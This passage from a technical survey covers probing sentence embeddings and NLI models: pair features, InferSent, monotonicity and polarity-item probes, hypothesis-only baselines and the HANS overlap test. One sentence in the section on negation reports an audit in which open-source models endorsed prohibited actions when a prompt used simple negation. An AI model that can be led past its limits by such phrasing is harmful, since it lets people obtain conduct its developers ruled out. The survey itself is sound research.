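Summed over the coordinates, this is zero exactly when no coordinate of *v* is larger than the matching coordinate of *u*.

The scheme fails on negation if the coordinates mark words. "No dog is running" entails "No brown dog is running", but the hypothesis adds "brown", so the count is 1 and the classifier wrongly rejects the entailment. The scheme handles negation if each coordinate instead stands for a possible world and is 1 when the sentence is false there. The premise then entails the hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis is false only in worlds where the premise is also false, so the same count, with the same weights, is zero for entailments and only for them. The classifier can also detect contradiction, because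 Σ(1 − *u*ᵢ)(1 − *v*ᵢ) counts the worlds where both sentences are true and expands to only a constant and sums of *u*, *v* and *u* ∘ *v*. For Bowman's formulas with six variables, 64 coordinates would be enough.

No encoder for English could keep a coordinate for every possible world. Still, the example separates the classifier's abilities from the encoder's. The four features are enough to express entailment exactly, provided the coordinates stand for the right things. If they stand for something else, the vectors may hold all the necessary information and logistic regression may still fail. (An MLP can approximate products in its hidden layer, so for an MLP the extra features are more of a convenience.)

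A classifier's accuracy depends on training as well as on what the classifier can express. Mou and colleagues trained an encoder and a softmax classifier together on SNLI and varied the classifier's input features. Joining *u* and *v* gave 79.3% accuracy, even though each label's score is then a sum of separate terms for *u* and *v*. Adding the signed difference raised accuracy to 81.6%, although the classifier could already compute it. They conclude that the extra feature makes good weights easier to find. Adding the product as well raised accuracy to 82.1%.

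When the encoder learns along with the classifier, the features also shape the vectors. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on inference pairs with various features, discarded the classifier and measured how well the closeness of two vectors correlated with human similarity ratings. The correlation was 66.04 after training with [*u*; *v*] and 80.78 after training with [*u*; *v*; |*u* − *v*|]. Adding the product as a fourth part lowered it slightly, to 80.44. The derivation above suggests why [*u*; *v*] did worst. An additive classifier never compares a coordinate of *u* with the same coordinate of *v*, so training does little to make the encoder place similar sentences close together.

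### What single sentence vectors retain

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences to test what a classifier can recover about length, word content and word order from one sentence vector rather than a pair. They compared averaged word vectors with the vectors of an LSTM autoencoder, a network that encodes a sentence and then tries to reproduce it.

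To test whether sentence vectors encode word order, Adi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of two words came first in a sentence, given the sentence vector and the vectors of both words. The classifier reached 91% accuracy with sentence vectors from the largest autoencoder. With averaged word vectors it reached 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues suggest that some words tend to come before others in English, which the classifier can learn from the two word vectors alone.

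Classifiers could also predict a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors. They chose among eight length ranges with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. The vector contains this information as an unintended side effect of averaging. The coordinates of word vectors vary around roughly zero, so averaging more of them gives a shorter vector. A user who compares only the directions of vectors would not notice this effect.

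Conneau and colleagues found something similar in their ten probing tasks of 2018. A classifier trained on averaged word vectors identified the tense of the main verb 89.1% of the time, though an average doesn't mark which verb is the main one. That information is rarely necessary, because the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs in 95.2% of the test sentences. On a task that does depend on word order, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, accuracy with averaged vectors was 50.8%, which is chance.

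### InferSent

An encoder trained on inference labels is a natural candidate for producing vectors that reveal inference relations. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained seven kinds of encoder on SNLI, and the best became known as InferSent. InferSent runs one LSTM over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, concatenates their hidden states at each word, and takes the largest value in each coordinate across all words.

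Conneau and colleagues trained the encoder jointly with a classifier that had a hidden layer of 512 units and took [*u*; *v*; |*u* − *v*|; *u* ∘ *v*] as input. The trained model scored 84.5% on SNLI's test set. They then probed the encoder by freezing it and training new classifiers on its vectors for other tasks.

One of these was entailment in SICK. A typical pair has "A man is typing on a machine used for stenography" as premise and "The man isn't operating a stenograph" as hypothesis, and the label is contradiction. Logistic regression on the four pair features gave these accuracies:

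| Encoder | Accuracy on SICK (%) |
|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 78.6 |
| SkipThought, trained to predict neighbouring sentences | 82.3 |
| InferSent's network, trained on film-review sentiment | 83.1 |
| InferSent's network, untrained | 83.4 |
| InferSent, trained on SNLI | 86.3 |

InferSent also beat the best system with hand-made features, which scored 84.5%. Its vectors carry over to inference pairs from another dataset, SICK, although SICK is fairly similar to SNLI. Conneau and colleagues treat it as a version of SNLI from another domain.

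The untrained network, which passes ordinary GloVe vectors through LSTMs with random weights, comes within 2.9 points of InferSent's 86.3%. Always choosing SICK's most common label scores 56.7%, so most of InferSent's gain over that baseline is possible without training the encoder. A likely reason is that two sentences with many words in common get similar vectors even from a random network, and the pair features let the classifier measure that similarity. SICK also has shortcuts. Lai and Hockenmaier, whose earlier work Conneau and colleagues cited in 2018, found that merely checking for negation words gives good accuracy on it.

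Better scores on SNLI also don't guarantee better vectors for other purposes. Of the seven encoders, one that used attention to weight the words scored 82.5% on SNLI, while one that averaged the LSTM memory vectors scored 78.2%. But the averaging encoder did slightly better on the other tasks, with 83.1% against 82.1%. Conneau and colleagues suspect that some encoders specialise too much in SNLI and drop information that isn't needed to predict its labels. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) notes that InferSent's design builds in very little about language, so whether its vectors have the right structure depends largely on the training data.

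### Training tasks compared

InferSent differed from its competitors in both design and training. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues separated the effects of the two by training a smaller version of InferSent's design on several tasks with the same word vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three probes of single sentences and for entailment in SICK. "Word content" means picking out which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, and "top phrases" means identifying the sentence's sequence of top-level phrases, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

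| Training of the encoder | Word content | Top phrases | Number of the subject | SICK entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 88.8 | 71.8 | 85.8 | 80.8 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 17.5 | 74.9 | 87.0 | 75.3 |
| Translating into French | 58.3 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| Translating into Finnish | 58.3 | 82.5 | 90.3 | 81.7 |
| Writing out the parse tree | 10.3 | 89.6 | 95.1 | 74.8 |
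| Predicting the next sentence | 35.7 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Natural language inference | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| *Averaged word vectors, no encoder* | 91.6 | 68.1 | 82.1 | 78.9 |

Training on inference produced the best vectors for inference, but the worst of any network in the table for recovering phrases and the subject's number. Training on parse trees did the opposite, though its grammar scores are inflated because the same parser produced both its training data and the labels for those probes. Training on translation preserved more grammatical information than training on inference, but training on French translation produced vectors slightly less useful for SICK than those from random weights.

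This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vectors that preserve more sentence structure must be better for inference. One explanation is that SICK doesn't require much structure. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector, word content was the only probe whose scores rose with the scores on every practical task, including SICK. Conneau and colleagues conclude that a classifier can do quite well by knowing which words a sentence contains.

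The classifier may also be responsible. Logistic regression on pair features compares *u* and *v* one coordinate at a time, and only the inference-trained encoder had learned to make its coordinates comparable in this way. A parse-trained encoder may store the words in a form that its own decoder could use but this classifier can't. The autoencoder's low word-content score suggests that this can happen. It had learned to reproduce whole sentences from their vectors, so the vectors must contain the words, but the probe identified the right word only 17.5% of the time.

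### Translation encoders and kinds of inference

A single score for SICK or SNLI mixes many kinds of inference. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to know which kinds translation encoders support. They trained four systems to translate English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and German, and took sentence vectors from the frozen English encoders. For test data, they used datasets in which White and colleagues had converted existing linguistic annotations into premises and hypotheses, with two labels, entailed and not entailed:

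- **Paraphrase.** "Iran possesses five research reactors" entails "Iran has five research reactors".
- **Pronouns.** "Chris was running after John, because he stole his watch" entails the same sentence with "John" in place of "he", but not with "Chris".
- **Roles.** "Berry Rejoins WPP Group" entails "Berry was sentient". The hypotheses cover sixteen properties that a participant in an event may have, such as being aware of it or changing because of it.

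Their main classifier was linear and took only [*u*; *v*] as input. They repeated the experiment with all four pair features, an MLP and a different pooling method. The table gives the range across the four translation systems, in per cent.

| | Most common label | Linear, [*u*; *v*] | MLP, four features | Network of White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 54.3–56.2 | 57.8–58.3 | 80.5 |
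| Pronouns | 50.0 | 49.8–50.0 | 49.8–50.1 | 49.5 |
| Roles | 65.4 | 72.1–74.2 | 72.4–73.7 | 80.6 |

The linear classifier's failure on paraphrases is weak evidence about the vectors. Judging whether "has" can replace "possesses" requires comparing the two sentences, and a linear classifier only adds a separate score for each. The second experiment is better evidence because its classifier could compare the sentences, and it still did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues also doubt the dataset. With three of the four encoders, the linear classifier did better when the substituted word was a different part of speech, so it may have been detecting bad grammar instead of bad paraphrases.

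The classifier is a less likely explanation for the pronoun result. An additive score ranks two hypotheses the same way whatever the premise, but each hypothesis here repeats the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, so a vector that recorded how plausible a sentence is would be enough. Neither classifier detected such information. The network of White and colleagues did no better, and the training set had only about 2,000 pairs, so the task may have been too hard for any method of this kind.

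Linear classifiers trained on the translation vectors beat always guessing the most common label for six of the sixteen role properties: physically existing, being sentient, being aware, acting by choice, existing beforehand and causing the event. Accuracy for awareness averaged 76.6%, compared with 60.9% for the most common label, but accuracy for being used in the event was only 34.7%, well below the 55.2% baseline. The six are mostly properties of whoever performs an action, which in English is usually the grammatical subject, so Poliak and colleagues leave open whether the encoders represent roles or just syntax. They also report that a model given only the hypotheses did better than their classifiers on roles, paraphrases and MNLI, so even the positive result is weak evidence of inference from one sentence to another.

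On MNLI, the linear classifiers scored 45.7% to 48.0%, while always predicting the most common label would score 35.6%. The MLP with all four features scored lower with every encoder, and with the German encoder the score fell from 48.0% to 41.3%. The larger input includes [*u*; *v*], so the extra features cannot have removed information. The lower scores must come from the MLP, the pooling or the way the classifier learned, so scores can differ this much even with the same encoder.

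### Function words

Function words such as "not", "some" and "below" determine much of a sentence's logic. Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, trained one encoder design on seven tasks and evaluated it on nine test sets for these words. In four of the sets, the task is to judge whether a single sentence sounds natural or has its boundary in the right place. The other five contain inference pairs. The researchers made these by altering MNLI pairs, usually by adding a negation or swapping a word, and then asked three people for new labels.

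In the inference tests, the frozen encoder processes each sentence separately, but the probe receives a vector for every word, so the tests don't strictly use pairs of sentence vectors. The probe uses attention to compare all the words of one sentence with all the words of the other. Like a joint encoder, it can look up whatever information in the premise is needed to judge the hypothesis. Kim and colleagues trained this probe on ordinary MNLI pairs and applied it to the altered pairs without further training. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the seven training tasks.

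| Encoder's training | Negation | Quantity | Spatial words | Prepositions | Comparatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 55 | 62 | 54 | 46 | 48 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 59 | 65 | 62 | 50 | 53 |
| Language modelling | 53 | 60 | 54 | 45 | 55 |
| Translation | 55 | 61 | 55 | 47 | 56 |
| Matching captions to images | 49 | 60 | 40 | 41 | 54 |
| *Individual human annotators* | 80 | 87 | 86 | 77 | 85 |

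Of the seven encoders, the inference-trained one was best on four of the five sets. The encoder trained on language modelling (predicting words from the words around them) had the highest average over all nine, but because of its scores on the single-sentence tests. The sets are small, so the differences between encoders are uncertain. The comparative set has only 89 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about five points, so its scores can't be used to rank the encoders.

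The inference-trained encoder has its clearest advantage on explicit negation. On sentences negated with "not", classifiers reached 53% accuracy with its vectors, 43% with the random encoder's and between 37% and 42% with all the others. With antonyms such as "dirty" and "clean", the inference-trained and random encoders both gave 65%. Inference training thus seems to help with the word "not" in particular, which fits how often "not" decides an inference label.

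The captions encoder had a more specific weakness with abstract uses of "below". When "below" was spatial ("below the knee"), classifiers answered 7 of 11 cases correctly with either the captions encoder or the inference-trained encoder. When it was abstract ("below 125 percent"), they answered none of 6 correctly with the captions encoder and 3 with the inference-trained encoder. These are very few cases, but one would expect this pattern from an encoder that had learned what sentences mean by matching them to pictures.

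It is less clear that the inference-trained encoder leads because it represents function words better. Its training used MNLI and an attention mechanism of the same design as the probe's, so its vectors already suited the probe. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the probe scored 75.6% with the inference-trained encoder and 73.8% with a randomly weighted one, which gives an idea of how much the probe can do alone. It scored 72.0% with vectors from translation and 72.6% with vectors from language modelling, both lower than with random weights. The probe also received each word's original vector from before the encoder, so it could largely bypass an encoder that contributed nothing.

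## Probes for monotonicity and word relations inside inference models

In natural logic, the label of a sentence pair that differs by one word depends on whether the context is upward or downward monotone and on which of the two words is more general. The classifiers in the previous section predicted only the label. Researchers have also probed networks trained on SNLI or MNLI for each of these facts separately, to find out what is missing when a network gets an inference wrong.

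These networks encode premise and hypothesis jointly, and the probes read the vectors of individual words, so the results don't show what a separate sentence vector contains.

### A dataset that labels both facts

Rozanova and colleagues built the NLI-XY dataset from contexts (sentences with a gap) and insertion pairs (two words or phrases, X and Y, that can fill the gap). The premise is the context with X in the gap, and the hypothesis is the same context with Y. Each context has a monotonicity label, and each insertion pair has a label for which term, if either, includes the other.

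The contexts come from two datasets, MED and HELP, that Hitomi Yanaka and colleagues released in 2019. MED is a hand-curated test set for monotonicity reasoning. HELP is an automatically generated training set meant to give inference models a better balance of upward and downward contexts. Most of the insertion pairs come from MoNLI, another test set built on word substitution. Rozanova and colleagues added some phrase pairs, such as "brown sugar" and "sugar".

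Combining pairs and contexts freely produces some odd sentences. In one example, not having swum in a person entails not having swum in an Irishman. Rozanova and colleagues kept these examples because the inference still holds.

They split the contexts and the insertion pairs into training, development and test sets before combining contexts with pairs, so no test example shares a context or an insertion pair with the training data. They also kept the training set small, with 2,894 examples against 5,356 for testing, because a probe that succeeds with little training data is better evidence that the information is easy to extract. Always giving the most common answer would score 50.6% for monotonicity and 40.5% for the word relation.

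The test set is balanced in a way that makes its scores easier to interpret. Of the pairs labelled entailment, 1,103 have an upward context and 1,066 a downward one, so a probe can't predict monotonicity just by detecting the network's answer. A network also can't score well with only one of the two facts:

- With only the word relation, its best strategy is to treat every context as upward. This gives the right label for all 2,708 upward examples and for the 516 downward ones in which neither term includes the other, or 60.2% in total.
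- With only the monotonicity, its best strategy is to answer "not entailment" every time, which scores 59.5%.

A score well above 60% therefore requires both facts.

### RoBERTa, BART and BERT

Rozanova and colleagues tested the transformers RoBERTa, BART and BERT. For each example, they concatenated the final-layer vectors of X in the premise and Y in the hypothesis to form the probe's input. They trained 20 linear probes for each property, with different limits on complexity. They measured complexity by the nuclear norm of the probe's weight matrix, which is roughly a continuous version of counting the independent directions in the vectors that the probe uses. They reported the accuracy of the probe with the highest selectivity, which is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on arbitrary ones.

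The table gives these accuracies, along with each network's own accuracy on inference labels in MED and NLI-XY, all in per cent.

| Network and its training | Monotonicity probe | Word-relation probe | MED labels | NLI-XY labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 59 | 84 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 84 | 76 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| BART-large, MNLI | 70 | 64 | 46.5 | 60.6 |
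| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 73 | 70 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 73 | 51 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| BERT-base, SNLI and HELP | 73 | 51 | 46.1 | 44.8 |

After RoBERTa was trained on MNLI alone, a probe could predict the word relation well from its vectors, but could predict monotonicity only a little better than chance. The model scored 59.0% on NLI-XY, close to the 60.2% that a network would get by treating every context as upward. A network that always answered "not entailment" would score about the same, but the errors suggest that RoBERTa was treating contexts as upward. Rozanova and colleagues broke the errors down by context and insertion pair, and found that the MNLI-trained networks answered consistently according to the word relation, regardless of the direction of the context.

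Further training on HELP raised the monotonicity probe's score from 59% to 84% and RoBERTa's MED score from 46% to 78%. The word-relation probe's score fell from 84% to 76%, so the improvement did not come from better information about word relations.

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that probe scores for monotonicity correlate with scores on the challenge sets. RoBERTa's results fit this conclusion well, but those of the other two networks don't. Three rows of the table have the same monotonicity score, 73%, but MED scores of 46%, 49% and 77%. BERT's monotonicity score was already 73% before any training on HELP, yet it got fewer NLI-XY labels right than a program that always answers "not entailment".

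One can partly defend the claim by considering monotonicity and the word relation together. BERT's word-relation probe reached only 51%, and a network that can't identify which word is more general can't get the label from monotonicity alone. But this does not explain BART's results. Training on HELP raised BART's two probe scores by only 3 and 6 points but its MED score by more than 30. Before that training, BART's vectors already contained much of the monotonicity information that the probe found afterwards, but BART apparently made little use of it.

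The probes may also miss information. After training on HELP, BART scores 79.3% on NLI-XY, which is higher than either of its probe scores, even though predicting the label requires both monotonicity and the word relation. The network may store monotonicity in the vectors of other words, such as "not", or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

### Accuracy and information

*Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen and Gao, 2022) covered more of the knowledge that logic-based inference programs need. Chen and Gao probed five transformers (two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, and DeBERTa) before any training on inference. For monotonicity, the probe had to label every word in a sentence as upward, downward or neither. They used a program to label the 5,000 training sentences, which came from MED, and tested the probe on a harder set with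 reliable labels.

The table shows percentage accuracy on five of their seven tasks. The ranges cover the five transformers, and the baseline is the best of four sets of word vectors that don't depend on context, one of which is random.

| What the probe had to find | Baseline | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How words modify or connect to each other | 71.3 | 88.9–93.4 | 89.3–92.3 |
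| Matching words, such as "saxophone" and "instrument" | 60.6 | 55.5–83.8 | 87.2–91.0 |
| The phrases that make two sentences contradict | 42.4 | 48.4–78.5 | 91.0–92.9 |
| Who a pronoun refers to | 51.3 | 49.4–51.8 | 61.5–88.6 |
| Monotonicity of each word | 51.9 | 38.1–54.9 | 50.1–65.7 |

Monotonicity was the hardest of these to find with either kind of probe. This task uses a single sentence, unlike NLI-XY, so the difficulty can't come from encoding two sentences at once. Training on MNLI raised the best monotonicity scores to between 58.0% and 68.7%, a gain of about 3 points for four of the transformers and 9.3 for the smaller RoBERTa. Chen and Gao suggest MNLI may have too few examples that depend on monotonicity. RoBERTa's improvement after training on HELP supports this.

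Chen and Gao also estimated how much information the network's vectors add to what ordinary word vectors provide. If *Z* is the label, *R* the network's vector and *B* the baseline vector, then

gain = H(*Z* | *B*) − H(*Z* | *R*).

H(*Z* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once *R* is known. Its true value is unknown, so researchers estimate it from a trained probe's average loss, which depends on how much probability the probe gives to the correct labels.

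By this measure, the gain was 0.78 to 0.90 for monotonicity but only 0.08 to 0.11 for word relations, although the probes were much more accurate on word relations. On monotonicity, DeBERTa had the highest accuracy of the five models but the smallest gain. The larger RoBERTa had the largest gain but only the fourth-highest accuracy.

Some of the estimates can't be right. For matching words, the estimated gain was 1.14 to 1.16, but that task has only two labels, so the gain can't exceed one bit. The baseline probes were probably confidently wrong on many test examples, which would make their loss very high and inflate the estimated gain of any network compared with them. The accuracies are therefore safer evidence, and they suggest that these transformers encode monotonicity weakly or in a form that is hard to extract.

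### The word "any"

Negative polarity items, such as "any" and "ever", are generally acceptable in downward monotone contexts. For example, "Mary didn't buy any books" is acceptable, but "Mary bought any books" is not. The inferences a person accepts in a context also predict whether that person finds "any" acceptable there. A language model that predicts "any" in the right places might therefore have learned about monotonicity without inference labels.

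In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) tested this with LSTMs trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. They used nine kinds of context, each in a downward and an upward version, such as "No teacher says …" and "Some teacher says …". The probe's input was the LSTM's memory vector just before the polarity item. This vector depends only on one unfinished sentence, so it is more like a sentence vector than anything in NLI-XY.

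A linear probe separated the two versions with 97% accuracy. When Jumelet and colleagues trained the probe on eight kinds of context and tested it on the ninth, accuracy ranged from 97% for "no" to 66% for superlatives. The LSTMs thus represent many, but not all, of these contexts in a similar way.

The LSTM predicts a word by comparing its memory vector with a weight vector for that word. Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how similar their weight vectors were to the probe's weight vector, and the median rank of eleven polarity items was 9. This result alone doesn't show that the probe had found monotonicity, because the downward contexts in their data are exactly those where a polarity item can come next, and the probe could have learned to detect that instead.

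To deal with this, they trained new LSTMs on text after removing every sentence that contained at least one of 40 polarity items. A probe still separated the two versions with 95% accuracy, so the LSTMs can learn to group these contexts without encountering "any".

In another experiment, they removed polarity items from only one kind of context at a time in the training text. The LSTMs still usually gave these words a higher probability in the downward version of that context. They did so for 65% to 89% of the test pairs, depending on the context, which was 2 to 15 percentage points less often than LSTMs trained on the full text. The models had evidently generalised from the other contexts.

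It remains unclear whether the LSTM learns which inferences are valid in these contexts or some other property that the contexts share, a question Jumelet and colleagues also raise. The nine kinds of context include questions, where it is hard to say what entailment would mean.

Bylinina and Tikhonov (2021), in *Transformers in the loop*, compared BERT and GPT-2 with human judgements rather than with logical categories. "No" and "at most" both create downward contexts, but in an earlier experiment people accepted the downward inferences 72% of the time with "no" and only 56% with "at most". Bylinina and Tikhonov put different quantifiers into 20,000 sentence frames and measured how well "any" fitted each version. Both models reproduced all the differences known from experiments with people, including those between contexts that logic treats alike.

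The transformers also treated "any" as less acceptable as the number in a phrase such as "at least five" increased, although the number does not affect monotonicity. Bylinina and Tikhonov ran the first experiment to test this on people, and the 656 participants showed the same trend. The transformers had learned something closer to people's graded impressions than to the logical property.

Handling "any" well does not guarantee correct inferences either. Bylinina and Tikhonov cite an earlier result in which BERT, trained on SNLI, labelled only 2.2% of MoNLI's downward examples correctly.

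More recently, Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a minimally different sentence, and measured how the probability of "any" or "ever" changed. In Pythia 1B, a small transformer, which components mattered depended on the kind of context. They conclude that models of this type don't use a single mechanism based on monotonicity. This doesn't refute the results for LSTMs, which have a different architecture, but those results may not carry over to current models.

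Current models have little trouble recognizing the correct use of polarity items. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 multilingual models on pairs of sentences in which only one uses a polarity item correctly. On the 212 English pairs, all 12 models preferred the correct sentence at least 98% of the time, while a model based on counts of five-word sequences did so 62% of the time.

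### Entailment inside large language models

Current chatbots are decoder-only models, which predict each word from the words before it. In *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) probed two of them using the SICK inference pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. The two models were Olmo 3 7B, trained almost entirely on English, and Tiny Aya Global, trained on many languages.

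The prompt contained both sentences and a request for one of the three labels. Ramos Fernandez recorded the vector at the prompt's last position in every layer and trained a linear probe on 4,439 pairs to predict the label. The table compares probes on the final layer with the models' own answers. Scores are F1 averaged over the three labels. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "neutral" scores about 0.25.

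| | English | Spanish | Dutch | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, own answers | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Olmo, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Aya, own answers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Aya, probe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Ramos Fernandez infers that both models encode entailment more reliably than they express it. Olmo's answers in Japanese were even worse than always saying "neutral". But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of SICK pairs how SICK's annotators use the three labels. The models had to infer this from the prompt and also put their answers into words. Ramos Fernandez suggests that Olmo's Japanese may be too weak to express its answers, although only 125 of its 4,906 answers in Japanese failed to match any label.

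As a control, Ramos Fernandez trained probes on arbitrary labels that depended only on the first noun in the pair. In the early layers, these probes did better than the probes for the real labels. After roughly ten to twelve layers, the probes for the real labels did better, and at the final layer of Olmo they scored 0.26 higher in English and 0.14 higher in Japanese. Information about the relation therefore becomes easier to extract as the model processes the prompt.

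This control doesn't rule out the shortcuts in SICK. In the English version, premise and hypothesis share 61% of their words on average when the label is entailment, 66% when it is contradiction and 36% when it is neutral. A probe that detected word overlap could pick out most neutral pairs, and negation words would then help separate contradiction from entailment.

Some probes worked in languages they weren't trained on. In Olmo's middle layers, for instance, probes trained on Spanish worked well on English and Dutch. Such a probe can't depend on particular Spanish words, but it could still depend on overlap, which follows the same pattern in all four languages. A test with NLI-XY's balanced design would be more informative, because its premise and hypothesis always share the same context and a negation word alone doesn't reveal the label.

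### Downward contexts in newer models

The models that failed on MED are small and old by current standards, yet RoBERTa and BART improved by about 30 points with suitable training data, so there is no reason to treat the weakness as permanent. But newer models still make errors with negation, the most common source of downward contexts.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of answers were the same as without the negation, in this case "Madrid". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation.

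These tasks differ from inference in a downward context. To answer the question about Spain, a model has to avoid the most familiar answer and choose among many acceptable ones. To infer "I did not eat any raspberries" from "I did not eat any fruit", it has to reverse the relation between two given words. Yoon and colleagues found that specialised components suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". That mechanism produces a suitable answer to a negated question, but it wouldn't help a model decide whether a statement about fruit entails one about raspberries.

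## What a probe's score can and cannot show

Whether an accuracy of 80% is good depends on what a classifier could score without the information the researcher is looking for, so researchers compare probes with baselines. Always giving the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI and 56.9% on SICK. Beating that shows only that the input is related to the labels. Averaged word vectors are a stricter baseline because they contain no word order. An untrained encoder has the same architecture and word vectors as the trained one, so any gain over it must come from training. For InferSent on SICK, that gain was only 2.9 points.

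### The hypothesis alone

None of these baselines tests whether the classifier needs both sentences. On SNLI, a classifier given only the hypothesis does far better than guessing, when it should do only slightly better.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the hypotheses without the premises to fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% of the labels right on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained InferSent's network on the hypotheses alone and reached 69.0% on SNLI, compared with 84.5% for InferSent given both sentences. InferSent therefore gains 50.2 points over always choosing the most common label,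 and 34.7 of those points are available without the premise.

The cues come from the way paid workers wrote the sentences. To write something true of a photo, many replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or had somebody sleeping, which rules out most activities. ("Cat" is a sign of contradiction too, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.) For neutral hypotheses, they added a cause or a purpose, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". This makes neutral hypotheses longer, and half of those with at least twelve words are neutral. (Length can mislead other probes as well, including those that count the propositions in a sentence.)

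Pair classifiers can easily use cues in the hypothesis alone. The additive score *s*(*u*, *v*) = *a*·*u* + *b*·*v* + *c* includes a hypothesis-only classifier, *b*·*v*. This helps explain how Mou and colleagues got 79.3% on SNLI from [*u*; *v*], although an additive score never compares the two sentences. A researcher can check for reliance on these cues by training the same classifier without *u*.

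Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets. The table lists them by size, with accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Added or removed adjectives | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Four captions as premise | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| School science | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
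| Common-sense likelihood | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| Paraphrase | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Roles | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| MNLI (development set) | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |

On roles, the hypothesis-only score beats the 80.6% that White and colleagues' network reached with both sentences.

Inference models use more than these cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three models that compare the two sentences directly scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used only fastText's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs.

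The problem also occurs when language models write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on another model's hypotheses than on SNLI, so text from different models may contain similar patterns.

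A low hypothesis-only score does not prove that a model uses the premise. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a deliberately difficult dataset, RoBERTa scored 42.6% from the hypothesis alone and 43.3% from both sentences.

### Word overlap

A classifier can also use both sentences but compare them crudely. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for three shortcuts that lead a model to answer "entailment". Each shortcut after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table. The last column gives the number of MNLI training pairs that fit each shortcut and the number that contradict it.

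| The model answers "entailment" if the hypothesis … | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Fit / contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| is a complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

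McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, from templates. All 30,000 of its pairs fit one of the shortcuts, but in half of them the hypothesis does not follow. They trained four networks, including BERT, on MNLI. All four were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed. When it didn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

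People find HANS hard too, but their errors look different. Paid online workers averaged 76% and were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair. Three linguists averaged 97%.

After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, every network except one that ignores word order did very well on HANS. The original failure therefore came largely from MNLI, which has few pairs that contradict the shortcuts, rather than from limits on what the networks can represent.

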